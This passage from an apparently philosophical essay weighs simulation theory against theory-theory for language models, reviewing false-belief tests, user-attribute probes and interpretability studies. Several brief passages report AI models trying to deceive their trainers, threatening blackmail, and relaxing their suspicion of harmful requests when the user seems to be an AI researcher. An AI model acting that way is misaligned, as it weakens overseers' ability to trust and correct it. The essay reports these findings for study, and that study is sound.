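| Steve wants | Steve believes | Before | Chance he goes to the store | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
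| a banana | no bananas at home | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 50% |
| a banana | bananas at home | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 22% |
| a biscuit | no bananas at home | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 6% |
| a biscuit | bananas at home | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 22% |

The products add up to 0.18, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The chance that Steve wants a banana rises from 50% to 72%, and the chance that he thinks he has none rises from 20% to 56%. The observer can reach these figures even while looking at a full bowl of bananas, because the calculation concerns what Steve believes.

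The psychological theory is in the fourth column. A common version makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × *U*), where *U* is the reward the person expects from the action minus its cost, and β measures how reliably people choose the better option. If β is 1 and going to the store is better than staying in by 2.2 units, the chance of going is 0.9. As Gordon pointed out, an observer could also fill in this column by using her own planning, so the formula alone does not rule out simulation.

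### A theory of mind as a programming language

Steve's table is useless for predicting anyone else. Cuzzolin (2026) objects in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that theory-theory seems to require people to store a very large number of theories about others, which would be wasteful. A theory-theorist would answer that people have one general theory and use it to build a small model of each situation, but she would then have to explain what the general theory is.

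Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) observe in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that existing inverse-planning models each describe a single kind of situation. One well-known model uses a hungry student's path across a campus to infer what she wants and where she thinks the food trucks are. Its inferences closely match human judgements, but its code mixes psychology with facts about walking distances and solid brick walls. Chandra and colleagues compare such a model to a circuit diagram, which applies the theory of electromagnetism without stating it.

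One proposal is that a theory of mind is a small programming language specialized for describing agents. An example is memo, a language that cognitive scientists already use, with statements such as "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". Suppose Ali likes good bars but hates walking. A line of memo can make his chance of choosing each bar proportional to exp(quality − distance). Zoe wants to meet him, so a "thinks" statement puts a model of Ali inside the model of Zoe, and she chooses her bar based on what she expects him to do. Programmers can nest these statements to any depth, so one fixed language can describe any number of people thinking about each other.

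Much of memo's theory of minds is in what the language forbids. If a programmer writes that Zoe goes to whichever bar Ali is in, memo's compiler rejects the program, because Zoe doesn't know where he is. In a more general language for probabilistic reasoning, the equivalent program runs and gives the result that the two are almost certain to meet, as if Zoe knew where Ali was.

Removing the statement "thinks" and the related "observes" from the language gives a simpler theory, in which a program can represent what people want and know but not what they wrongly believe. Chandra and colleagues applied this version to a task in which a child learns that a sweet box contains a pencil and then guesses what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. The closest program they could write predicts "a pencil", the mistake three-year-olds make. The same version handles a task that young children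 pass, in which they give an adult broccoli because she seems to like it, even though the children prefer crackers.

Chandra and colleagues also connected memo to a language model, DeepSeek v4. They gave it memo's manual and a problem in which Travis, who lives in San Diego, buys a plane ticket to visit Rachel at her University of California campus. The task was to judge whether he thinks she studies at Irvine. The language model listed the campuses and rated each way of reaching them. It rated flying to Berkeley 5 and driving there 1, but flying to nearby Irvine −2 and driving there 4. It then wrote a memo program that inferred Travis's belief from the ticket and found Irvine unlikely. When the problem was only about driving times, it wrote ordinary code with no agents.

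So a language model can recognize when a problem calls for a theory of mind and apply one that someone has supplied. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show what the model does unaided, since the memo program carried out the inference about Travis. But their proposal separates two ways a mindreader can go wrong. Its theory of mind may be faulty, or it may apply a good theory to the wrong facts about the world.

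*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many errors on altered tasks, such as the story with the transparent popcorn bag, disappear when the experimenter spells out what the change implies about the physical situation. A theory-theorist can say that the models understood Sam all along but missed a fact about the bag. That seems right for many of the errors, although a hint that Sam can see the popcorn also supplies part of the inference about Sam's mind that the task is meant to test.

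### What chatbots store about their users

If a model applies a theory to people, it should keep track of facts about them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence of this in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or social class, then trained probes to identify these attributes from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B as it read the conversations. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate.

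The researchers then changed the activations to make the model treat the user as, say, richer or poorer, and asked 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4, as judge, matched each answer to the right kind of user at least 93% of the time. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

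The probe results now look much weaker. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same attributes from short runs of words and letters in the conversations, without using a language model. Its accuracy was 98% for age and 92% for gender, compared with 98% and 94% for the published probes. A word counter can infer a user's age from a mention of grandchildren, for example. The paper concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that the language model has a model of its user, though it may well have one. The interventions are better evidence because they edit the language model's internal states, which a word counter doesn't have.

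A model may not use a fact about the user even when a probe can find it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) added men's and women's names as sign-offs to more than a thousand prompts. Probes could recover the gender of the name with up to 72% accuracy, but the name had no effect on the models' answers. Gender-associated differences in the prompts' wording did affect the answers.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed around this problem. It uses two identical copies of a model. The first reads a real conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether his intent is benign. The second never sees the conversation. One small component compresses the first copy's activations into 128 numbers, and another adds them to the second copy's activations. Training adjusts only these two components, until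 the second copy gives the same answers as the first. The 128 numbers must therefore contain the model's conclusions about the user, in a form the model can use.

Holmov and colleagues tried this on three models with seven or eight billion parameters and 13 attributes, including income, education, trust in AI and intent. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the numbers changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits. The edits were fairly imprecise, since they also changed answers about the other attributes 37% of the time.

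A model's estimates of its user's attributes also affect how it behaves. When Holmov and colleagues edited Llama's estimate of the user's intent from hostile to benign, its refusals of the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Editing its estimate of the user's gender had no more effect than a random change. They also found that each model's default user is male, European, middle-income, apolitical and well-meaning.

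Holmov and colleagues' method also addresses a weakness in earlier work. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on short introductions that state or hint at a user's background, and the probes reached 100% accuracy. When Holmov and colleagues built similar probes from explicit cues, they scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on new examples of the same kind but only about 0.4 on real conversations.

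*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined how a model infers an attribute of a user from a clue. In one example, a user mentions liking the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model has to fill in the user's gender on a Wikipedia-style information card. The paper traced the answer to individual neurons, some of which respond to text associated with one gender. It left most of this circuit for later work, but the model seems to be applying a rather crude generalization about men and gyms.

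### Premises or settings

A theory-theorist will see these attributes as premises. The user has little money, and people with little money care about price, so the user will prefer the cheaper flight. One argument that supports this reading is that Stich and Nichols's off-line decision system takes only beliefs and desires as input, and being poor or 68 is neither a belief nor a desire. Someone simulating a stranger of 68 would first have to work out what he probably wants and believes, which seems to require general knowledge about people of his age.

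The simulationist can reply that a language model doesn't need this first step. Given a text that begins "From the diary of a retired miner", a model can write in the miner's voice without being told what miners want. A direction in the activations that stands for "older user" might work in the same way, by setting the persona the network uses to predict what the user will like or say next. The network in Andreas's encyclopedia experiment had such a setting for the type of author, and the experiment didn't require it to reason from facts about authors.

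One of Holmov and colleagues' results favours the simulation view. The directions for a hostile manner, ill intent, distrust of AI and intolerance of errors were nearly the same. If the models applied a theory of minds, we would expect them to represent these traits separately, since a user can distrust AI and still be friendly. A single direction looks more like a choice between two stock characters, the nice user and the nasty one. But the models were small, and about half of the conversations used in training were attempts to get harmful answers, in which these traits probably go together.

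The Hawaii answer doesn't fit either account well. A premise about someone's income should affect which flight the chatbot recommends, but it is no reason to think the direct flights don't exist. The chatbot also doesn't seem to have put itself in the user's place. It may have been telling a poorer user what it took to be convenient, or the edit may have been strong enough to change its other beliefs.

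Most of these experiments also measure how the Assistant treats a user, which is only indirect evidence of how the network predicts what the user will do. They show that models store conclusions about people and act on them. Theory-theory predicts this, but so does any version of simulation theory in which the simulator needs to know who is being simulated.

### Tiehen's causal argument

Another opponent of the theory-theorist's case, Tiehen, accepts theory-theory about people. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that a theory of mind is a causal theory, and that language models lack one because they cannot understand causation.

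Tiehen takes the second premise from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes knowing which things occur together from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. Church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836 show that a day's chance of rain was 71% higher if the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. The economists who studied the records do not think the prayers caused the rain. Long droughts led people to pray, and in Murcia they also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is higher than P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) need not be, where "do" means that someone has the prayers held regardless of the weather. A learner that starts without causal assumptions cannot tell from any amount of such data whether prayer causes rain, because the records would look the same either way. Tiehen holds that language models are learners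 of this kind.

The first premise is close to Gopnik and Wellman's account. Tiehen illustrates the premise with a toy theory in which bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone who had never heard of pain or anxiety could learn what they are from their places in this chain, but only if she already understood what "causes" means.

Tiehen acknowledges that models do well on tests, and cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about six layers of nested mental states, compared with 82% for people. But he argues that a model can answer such questions by learning how words for mental states are used with other words, without inferring any hidden cause. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the pain is hidden, but the word "pain" is as visible to the model as the word "crying". He adds that a model with a theory of mind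 should use it everywhere, to persuade, threaten or plead, and he saw little sign of this. He says that if models regularly appeared to lie or threaten blackmail to achieve their goals, that would be far better evidence against him than any test score.

Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim about deep learning is disputed. Applying that claim to language models is the weakest part of Tiehen's argument. The Murcia records are not enough to identify the causes because they contain only prayers and rain. The text that models learn from also includes the economists' explanation, along with reports of many experiments and statements about what causes what. People learn most of what they know about causes from others in this way. Tiehen could answer that a model learns only how the word "causes" is used, but that answer relies on his distinction between words and the things they stand for rather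 than on Pearl's result about data.

Models also learn from more than passive text. In reinforcement learning, a model's score depends on what it does. A model that edits a line of a program, runs it again and reads the new error message has intervened and seen the result. Pearl's restriction doesn't cover learners that can do this.

Research on user models bears on Tiehen's explanation of the test scores. Hostile users rarely state their intent, yet Holmov and colleagues could read an estimate of it from the model's activations and change the model's behaviour by editing that estimate. The model had therefore inferred an intent that the user had not stated. This doesn't fully answer Tiehen, because the experiment shows that the estimate causes the model's refusals, but not that the model represents the intent as a cause of what the user does. One study of GPT-4o found that it lacks a coherent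 causal model of this sort.

Tiehen's claim that models leave any theory of mind unused now looks less convincing. He himself mentions an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others which, taken at face value, shows a model trying to deceive the people training it. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that recent models can work out whom they are talking to from an email address or sometimes from writing style alone. When the user seems to be a well-known AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 can report less confidence about their own behaviour and become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. These changes, which appeared without a mindreading test, might still be learned associations between kinds of reader and kinds of reply, but they are signs of the everyday use that Tiehen said was missing.

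Tiehen sets simulation theory aside and asks what follows if theory-theory is true. A simulationist could therefore accept his whole argument and still think language models are mindreaders, because, on Goldman's account, a simulator needs no causal knowledge of the process she runs.

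## The case that neither account fits

Simulation theory says we predict other people by simulating them with our own minds, while theory-theory says we apply a theory of how minds work. A language model that predicts Sally will look in the basket may do neither. It may have trained on so many stories like Sally's that it recognizes the plot and gives the usual ending. Or it may track what has changed and which descriptions are now out of date, as it must when reading a computer program, and treat Sally's belief as another outdated description.

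These rival proposals lead to different predictions. A model that only recognized plots should fail when a story departs slightly from the usual one, as early models often did. A model that tracked changes in general should do better, and most of the evidence for such tracking comes from inside the network.

### Small changes to familiar stories

Early in 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could pass false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023) altered Kosinski's stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one of the original stories, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to Sam believing the label. The probability was still 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a trusted friend had told her what was inside, and 87% when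 she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

In the failure that is hardest to excuse, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves, and then both men come back. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had put the cat in the box himself. This question is no harder than the one about John. Ullman suspected that the model had learned from many such stories that people look for things where they aren't. Some of its answers also changed with small differences in typing. In one version of the transparent-bag story, an accidental double space changed the most likely completion from "popcorn" to "chocolate".

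Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average score, because someone who understood belief would not make them. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) then looked for failures more systematically in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*. They wrote a program that builds stories out of actions such as entering a room, moving an object, telling someone a secret or peeking unnoticed. The program records who knows what after every action, so it always has the right answers. It also searches for stories that the model under test gets wrong. On the hardest sets, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's to 0%.

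Those scores are closer to a worst case than an average, because the search picked stories for their difficulty. The models also had trouble tracking where objects really were. Anyone who loses track of the apple will also get Anne's belief about it wrong, however well they understand Anne.

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, wrote their stories by hand. They started from seven scenarios, altered each in up to ten ways, and put 1,088 questions to six open models released in 2023 and 2024. On average the models solved 67% of the unaltered false-belief tasks and 50% of the whole set. One alteration changed "in" to "on", which leaves the object in plain view when the character returns. The models solved 33% of these tasks on average, and Llama 3 70B, which had solved every unaltered task, solved only 20%.

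Asking the models to write down the character's belief after each sentence raised the average on unaltered tasks to 90%, but lowered it on the "on" stories to 24%. It also lowered the average from 38% to 26% on stories where the character has to work something out. In one of these, Esther gets a gift box from her parents, who know that the only sweets she likes are chocolate truffles. She shakes the box, reads the card and concludes that it contains truffles, but it contains licorice. Each model's score on each alteration seems to rest on 14 answers at most, so individual scores mean little. All six models did worse on most of the alterations than on the unaltered tasks when they wrote down the beliefs. Without that step the pattern was less uniform, and one model, Vicuna, did better on nine of the ten alterations.

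### A cue in the word "thinks"

Most of these studies show that models fail, but not what the models rely on instead. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) identified one cue that models rely on. They gave 17 open models 192 versions of twelve short stories in which one character moves another's belongings. The owner sees the move in half of the versions and misses it in the rest. The last sentence, which the model has to complete, is either "she thinks the book is in the" or "she goes to get the book from the".

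Larger models did better when the owner had missed the move, but worse when she had seen it. The wording of the last sentence explains much of this. These are the accuracies of OLMo 2 13B, a model with public training data, at the end of pre-training:

| Last sentence | Owner missed the move | Owner saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "thinks the book is in the" | 94% | 19% |
| "goes to get the book from the" | 54% | 90% |

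Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace this pattern to how people use the verb "think." A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store will usually say that Alex "knows" he went. "Alex thinks Bo went to the store" suggests that he may not have. A model trained on such sentences may learn that whatever follows "thinks" is often false. People's answers show a similar but much weaker effect.

To test this explanation, the researchers recorded OLMo 2 7B's activations on both wordings and averaged the difference between them. Adding this average difference to the model's activations as it read the "goes to get" stories had the same effect as the word "thinks". The model did better when the owner had missed the move and worse when she had seen it. The exact stories do not occur in OLMo 2's training data, so the model cannot have memorized them.

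This shortcut explains only part of the models' behavior. The accuracies in the table imply that, with "thinks", the 13B model chose the old location 94% of the time when the owner had missed the move and 81% when she had seen it, so what she saw made little difference. With "goes to get", the figures were 54% and 10%. In the 32B model the gaps were wider, at 33 points for "thinks" and 58 for "goes to get". Both the verb and what the owner had seen affected the models' answers, and what she had seen had a greater effect in the largest model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that the verb's influence does not rule out genuine mindreading.

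### What newer models get right

Models that reason in writing before they answer now answer correctly despite most of Ullman's alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a Claude model on new stories, written on the same principles, that the models could not have seen. The Claude model got full marks on every version of the popcorn-bag task with reasoning on, including the one with a transparent bag, but lost marks on several with reasoning off.

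Nearly all of the models still failed on two alterations. Both are versions of the cat story in which the returning character could see the object at once, because the containers are transparent or the object is on top of them. GPT-5 got half marks with transparent containers, and every other score was zero. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it while he is away. Claude wrote in its reasoning that Adu had missed the move and that the story was "a classic false belief task", and it concluded that he would look on the chest.

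That looks very much like recognizing a plot. De Haan and colleagues say instead that the model would need to picture the room to notice the difference. Adu might also naturally walk towards the chest before looking around, in which case the model's answer isn't clearly wrong. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) had already traced many failures on the transparent bag to a lack of common sense about see-through containers.

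Other tests show how quickly such results go out of date. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave almost 100% to the right one in every condition, while GPT-4o averaged 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 passed about 80% of the false-belief tasks, compared with about 55% for people and 36% for Claude Opus 4.1. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

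The argument from brittleness is therefore much weaker as a claim about what models can do. Ullman wrote that future models might well pass every variation, but that one could still doubt that they had a theory of mind, because people judge minds partly by what they believe produces the behaviour. For example, it isn't rude to ignore "have a nice day" when it comes from a recording triggered by a sensor. By the same reasoning, a few bad scores can't rule out mindreading. More informative tests examine how a model's answers fit together, or what happens inside it.

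### Predicting choices and explaining them

In the example of Steve and the bananas, the observer has one set of probabilities that Steve will go to the store, given what he wants and believes. She can use them forwards, to predict what he will do, or backwards, to explain what he has done. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether a model's predictions and explanations fit together in this way. To pass, a model's theory of minds did not have to resemble human psychology, but it had to be coherent, apply across different situations and give predictions consistent with its explanations.

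In their first task, Jason stands in a room next to a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what is really in them, what Jason believes is in them and which fruit he likes, and then asks which he will open. If Jason acts sensibly, he opens the box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes, so "box" is the right answer in 85% of the 243 combinations.

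GPT-4o's answers agreed better with a model of human reasoning that used beliefs, desires and costs than with simpler models that left out some of these. One of the simpler models always chose the box, but GPT-4o correctly predicted some of the long walks.

In the second task, Jason is at a foreign film festival where he doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each may be an action film, a romance or both. Waiting replaces walking and genres replace fruit, so every situation in the first task has an exact counterpart in the second. Muchovej and colleagues reasoned that a general theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action should produce matching answers in both tasks.

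GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings matched only loosely, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.78 when the task was to infer what Jason believed from his actions, but only 0.18 when it was to infer what he liked from them.

Muchovej and colleagues then compared the two directions within a single setting. They used Bayes' rule to calculate, from GPT-4o's predictions, what it should infer about Jason's mind from his actions, but its actual inferences did not match. They also tried a more lenient test. If GPT-4o infers that Jason dislikes apples because he walked to the basket, it should at least predict that he will walk to the basket when it is told that he dislikes apples. GPT-4o often failed this test too.

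Much of this counts against the claim that GPT-4o applied a theory of minds, and it supports Tiehen's conclusion without relying on his argument about causation. The comparison between the two settings is less decisive, because walking fifty steps and waiting an hour and a half may not be equally unpleasant, and Muchovej and colleagues did not give people both tasks to check how well their answers matched. The comparison also matters less to a simulationist, since someone who predicts Jason by imagining what she would do herself could easily be patient about walking and impatient about waiting. The lenient test is harder for a simulationist to dismiss. If someone explained Jason's walk by trying out different likes and dislikes until one of them sent her to the basket, her explanation would automatically pass.

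The experiment used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which had to pick an answer without writing out any reasoning. Muchovej and colleagues expected similar results from other models, but they tested only this one. A model that reasons first could check its explanation by using it to make a prediction, and might pass for that reason alone.

### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

In 1990 the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik devised a version of the false-belief task that uses a photograph in place of a belief. Someone photographs an object, the object moves, and the experimenter asks where it is in the photograph. As with Sally's belief, the right answer is the old location, but working this out takes no knowledge of minds, only an understanding that the photograph records how things were. If people used a mechanism dedicated to minds, it should respond to Sally and not to the photograph.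 Brain imaging has found a region on the right side, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, that responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) makes the same comparison inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with some checks in Gemma-2-27B-it, and adds a third task, in Python. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so later changes to `a` don't affect `b`, whereas `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes whenever `a` does.

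| Task | The record goes out of date | The record stays up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice drives past a food truck on Elm Avenue. Then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice watches Bob move the truck. |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck. Then Bob moves it. | Bob moves the truck before the picture. |
| Code | `b = a.copy()`, then an item in `a` changes. | `b = a`, then an item in `a` changes. |

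The questions are where Alice would go to find the truck, where the photograph shows it, and what the changed item is in `b`.

Sahin and colleagues tested each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads by activation patching, replacing its output on one prompt with its output on another. Suppose that in one story the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane after Alice has gone, and in the other it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. She will look on Elm Avenue in both stories, so a head that carries the answer will have no effect when its output moves from the second story to the first. But a head that carries the information that her belief is up to date should push the first answer to Juniper Lane, which is wrong in both stories. Other pairs kept Alice equally well informed and changed only the answer.

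Sahin and colleagues found two largely separate groups of heads. Heads that detect divergence, meaning that a record no longer matches the world, are mostly in layers 29 to 35, and heads that retrieve the answer are in layers 36 to 46. When the researchers changed both the divergence and the answer, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two simpler comparisons. Across all the heads, the correlation between this sum and the combined effect was 0.98, and the result for Gemma was similar.

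Sahin and colleagues then compared the tasks by listing, for each one, how strongly each of the 1,920 heads affected the answer when only divergence changed. The list for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the list for photographs and at 0.87 with the list for code. So largely the same heads matter for whether Alice knows about the truck and whether a Python list is a copy. The retrieval heads were also much the same across tasks, and they did similar work in stories with neither a belief nor a photograph.

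Correlations alone could mean that the same heads do different jobs at different times. To rule this out, Sahin and colleagues took 22 of the divergence heads and measured the average difference in their outputs between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs. They added this difference to the same heads' outputs while the model processed stories about beliefs. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A gain of one logit makes a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to its rival.

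On the belief stories, the photograph-derived change pushed the model towards the wrong location by 23.2 logits more than a random change of the same size. The corresponding figures were 20.9 for a change derived from the belief stories themselves and 15.6 for one derived from Python. Reversing the changes reversed the effects.

The transfer was weaker in other directions. On photograph prompts, the belief-derived change had 68% of the effect of the photograph-derived one, and the code-derived change had only 23%. On code prompts, neither of the story-derived changes reached 40% of the effect of the code-derived one. The tasks share much, but not all, of this signal.

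This result makes plot recognition unlikely as the whole explanation, at least for these models, because nothing in a three-line Python program resembles the plot of a story about a food truck. In the stories, the out-of-date location always comes first, so the heads might only have been marking the first place mentioned as the answer. Sahin and colleagues tested this simpler explanation with Python programs in which they varied the answer's position separately from whether the list was a copy or an alias. The heads' outputs followed the difference between copy and alias much more closely than the position.

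They also tested how the two groups of heads work together. Adding the signal for an out-of-date belief just before the last retrieval heads moved those heads' attention from the truck's new location to its old one, and subtracting it did the opposite. The model's final answers changed less than its attention did. In stories where the character was up to date, adding the signal cut accuracy from 93% to 64%. In false-belief stories, subtracting it lowered accuracy only from 97% to 94%, so the model must have had other ways of reaching the right answer.

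### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) had earlier worked out in more detail how a model retrieves what a character believes. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, they used short stories about two people in a restaurant. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other is doing. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

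The mechanism they found, which they call a lookback, works much like a cloakroom. An attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the other half to its owner, who doesn't need to carry the coat around all evening. When she wants it, the attendant matches the halves. A language model reads a story before it knows what the question will be, so it too has reason to store things where it can find them later. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the lookup goes like this:

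1. As the model reads, it labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label for the drink. This binds the three together.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model brings copies of their labels to the end of the prompt. It matches them with the stored labels and retrieves "second drink".
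4. It uses this label to find the second drink in the story and retrieve the word "coffee".

The evidence for the last two steps comes from an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They took activations from a story with other drinks, in which the right answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink, and inserted them at the end of the original prompt, whose right answer was "coffee". If the activations held a word, the model should now output "tea", and it did when the activations came from layers after 56. With activations from layers 34 to 52, it output "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the right answer to neither story. The middle layers must therefore have been carrying a place in a list instead of a word.

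Another lookback handles what characters can see. If Bob can't see Carla and the model is asked what he believes her cup contains, the correct answer is "unknown". When the text says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model creates a label for that sentence and later uses it to retrieve information about Carla, which it adds to what Bob knows. Copying that sentence's activations from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink in her cup.

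Sahin and colleagues think the two findings describe parts of one process. In their account, divergence heads determine whether the model needs the old value or the current one, and a lookback then finds the word. Matching labels isn't specific to beliefs. Earlier research had found related labels in models that were only tracking which object was where. If both parts are general, a model could pass the Sally-Anne task with the mechanisms it uses to follow a program, without a simulation of Sally or a theory about her.

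Sahin and colleagues are more cautious than that. They studied only three story templates and two models from 2024, and they note that failing to find a belief-specific circuit does not prove there is none. They also acknowledge that with only two possible locations, it is hard to tell a signal that points to the right one from a signal that just biases the model towards one of them.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents, also called Mechanist, that designs and runs interpretability experiments by itself. One of these experiments may have found a belief-specific component in Pythia-1B, a small language model. The model was told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey, and was then asked either where the final is or what James believes. Switching off a single attention head cut its accuracy on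 people's beliefs from 86% to 34%, but left its accuracy on the facts at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

Those heads clearly do different things, but the difference may have nothing to do with minds. The prompt explicitly gives James's belief, so the model can copy it from the text, whereas it has to recall the location of the final from memory. A sentence about what a misprinted brochure says would create the same contrast, but Wang and colleagues describe no such control. The photograph comparison is designed to test for this, and until someone runs it on these heads, calling them "belief heads" goes beyond the evidence.

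### General tools and knowledge of minds

Even if every component is general, the model may still have a theory. An accountant calculating tax uses the same arithmetic as a grocer adding up a bill. A brain scan of her multiplying would show nothing about tax, yet she couldn't do the job without knowing tax law. Similarly, a theory-theorist can accept that a model uses general mechanisms to retrieve an outdated location, and still ask how the model determined that the location was outdated.

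The three tasks need different knowledge at this point. The photograph task requires the knowledge that pictures don't change after they are taken, and the code task requires knowledge of what `.copy()` does. Alice's story requires the knowledge that someone who has driven away doesn't see what happens behind her, and that people go on believing what they last saw. This is just the sort of principle theory-theorists have in mind. Sahin and colleagues measured heads at the end of the prompt, after the model had processed the whole story. They did not trace how the model got from Alice's driving away to the signal that her belief was out of date. The visibility lookback shows part of such a step, though those stories include explicit statements of who can see whom.

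A simulationist can make the same reply. Someone who predicts Alice by pretending to be her must keep what Alice knows separate from their own knowledge, and a general way of marking information as out of date would help with that. So the shared heads are evidence against a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds. Some theory-theorists expect to find such a mechanism in people, but neither account requires it.

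Defenders of the deflationary view can answer that this makes theory-theory very easy to satisfy. If all a model has learned about minds is that people are unaware of changes they haven't seen, it has a rule about records with one clause for people. Gopnik and Wellman required much more, a coherent and abstract account of how hidden states cause behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions and explanations did not fit together as such an account requires. For GPT-4o, and for models that have to answer without reasoning first, the deflationary view seems at least as good as either of the others.

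False-belief tasks separate what a character believes from what is true by making everything else easy. Alice wants tacos, the truck sells tacos, and the only open question is which of two streets she thinks the truck is on. A mechanism that chooses between an old value and a new one can answer that question. But it can't explain how a model works out that Mara will tell her sister she is fine about the cancelled holiday and then quietly look for other flights, because the prompt contains no earlier version of Mara's reaction to retrieve. The model has to predict what she will do from what she wants and believes, and simulation theory and theory-theory were meant to explain that step.

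## What would count as simulation when every ability is learned

Suppose researchers traced every step by which a model predicts that Mara will make light of the cancelled holiday and rebook by herself, and found a group of components that takes her desires and beliefs as input and outputs her decision. They could agree on every detail of this circuit and still disagree about whether it simulates Mara or applies a theory of how people behave, partly because philosophers have defined "simulate" in more than one way. The argument from personas to simulation theory works only if people who call language models simulators mean the same thing by the word as philosophers do.

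### Resemblance and reuse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the definitions of simulation with an example in which Lisa looks at a yellow banana and a friend who can't see it pictures one. It seems natural to say that the friend's mental image simulates Lisa's experience, and the simplest reason is that the two are alike. On a definition based on this likeness, one mental state simulates another if it resembles the other in significant respects, such as what they represent, how they feel or what they lead to.

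But if the image resembles Lisa's experience, then her experience also resembles the image, so Lisa would be simulating her friend just by looking at a banana. To prevent this, Goldman added in 2006 that the simulating state must perform its function by resembling the other state. This excludes Lisa's case because sight does not have the function of resembling mental images, though mental images plausibly have the function of resembling sight.

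Susan Hurley objected in 2008 that the kind of process theory-theorists describe could also meet this definition. Suppose that picturing things works like a computer simulation, producing images from stored information about vision. The friend's image would resemble Lisa's experience, as it is meant to, so it would count as a simulation even though it came from the information-rich process that theory-theorists describe. Hurley proposed to define simulation by reuse instead. On her definition, the friend simulates Lisa if she produces the image with her own visual system, whose main function is seeing. The encyclopedia contrasts the friend with Rosanna, who reasons so well that she can work out the image from her detailed knowledge of vision. Rosanna's image may be just as good, but it is not a simulation because her visual system had no part in producing it.

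Goldman replied that reuse isn't enough either. Someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana is reusing their own visual system but isn't simulating what Lisa sees. The encyclopedia therefore defines one state as simulating another if the first both resembles the second and comes from reusing the type of mechanism that produced the second.

The same definition covers decisions. When Ana pictures the chessboard from her opponent's side, her pretend decision to retreat the knight resembles the one her opponent makes, and she reaches it with the same skill she uses to choose her own moves.

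### Why the physics analogy fits both accounts

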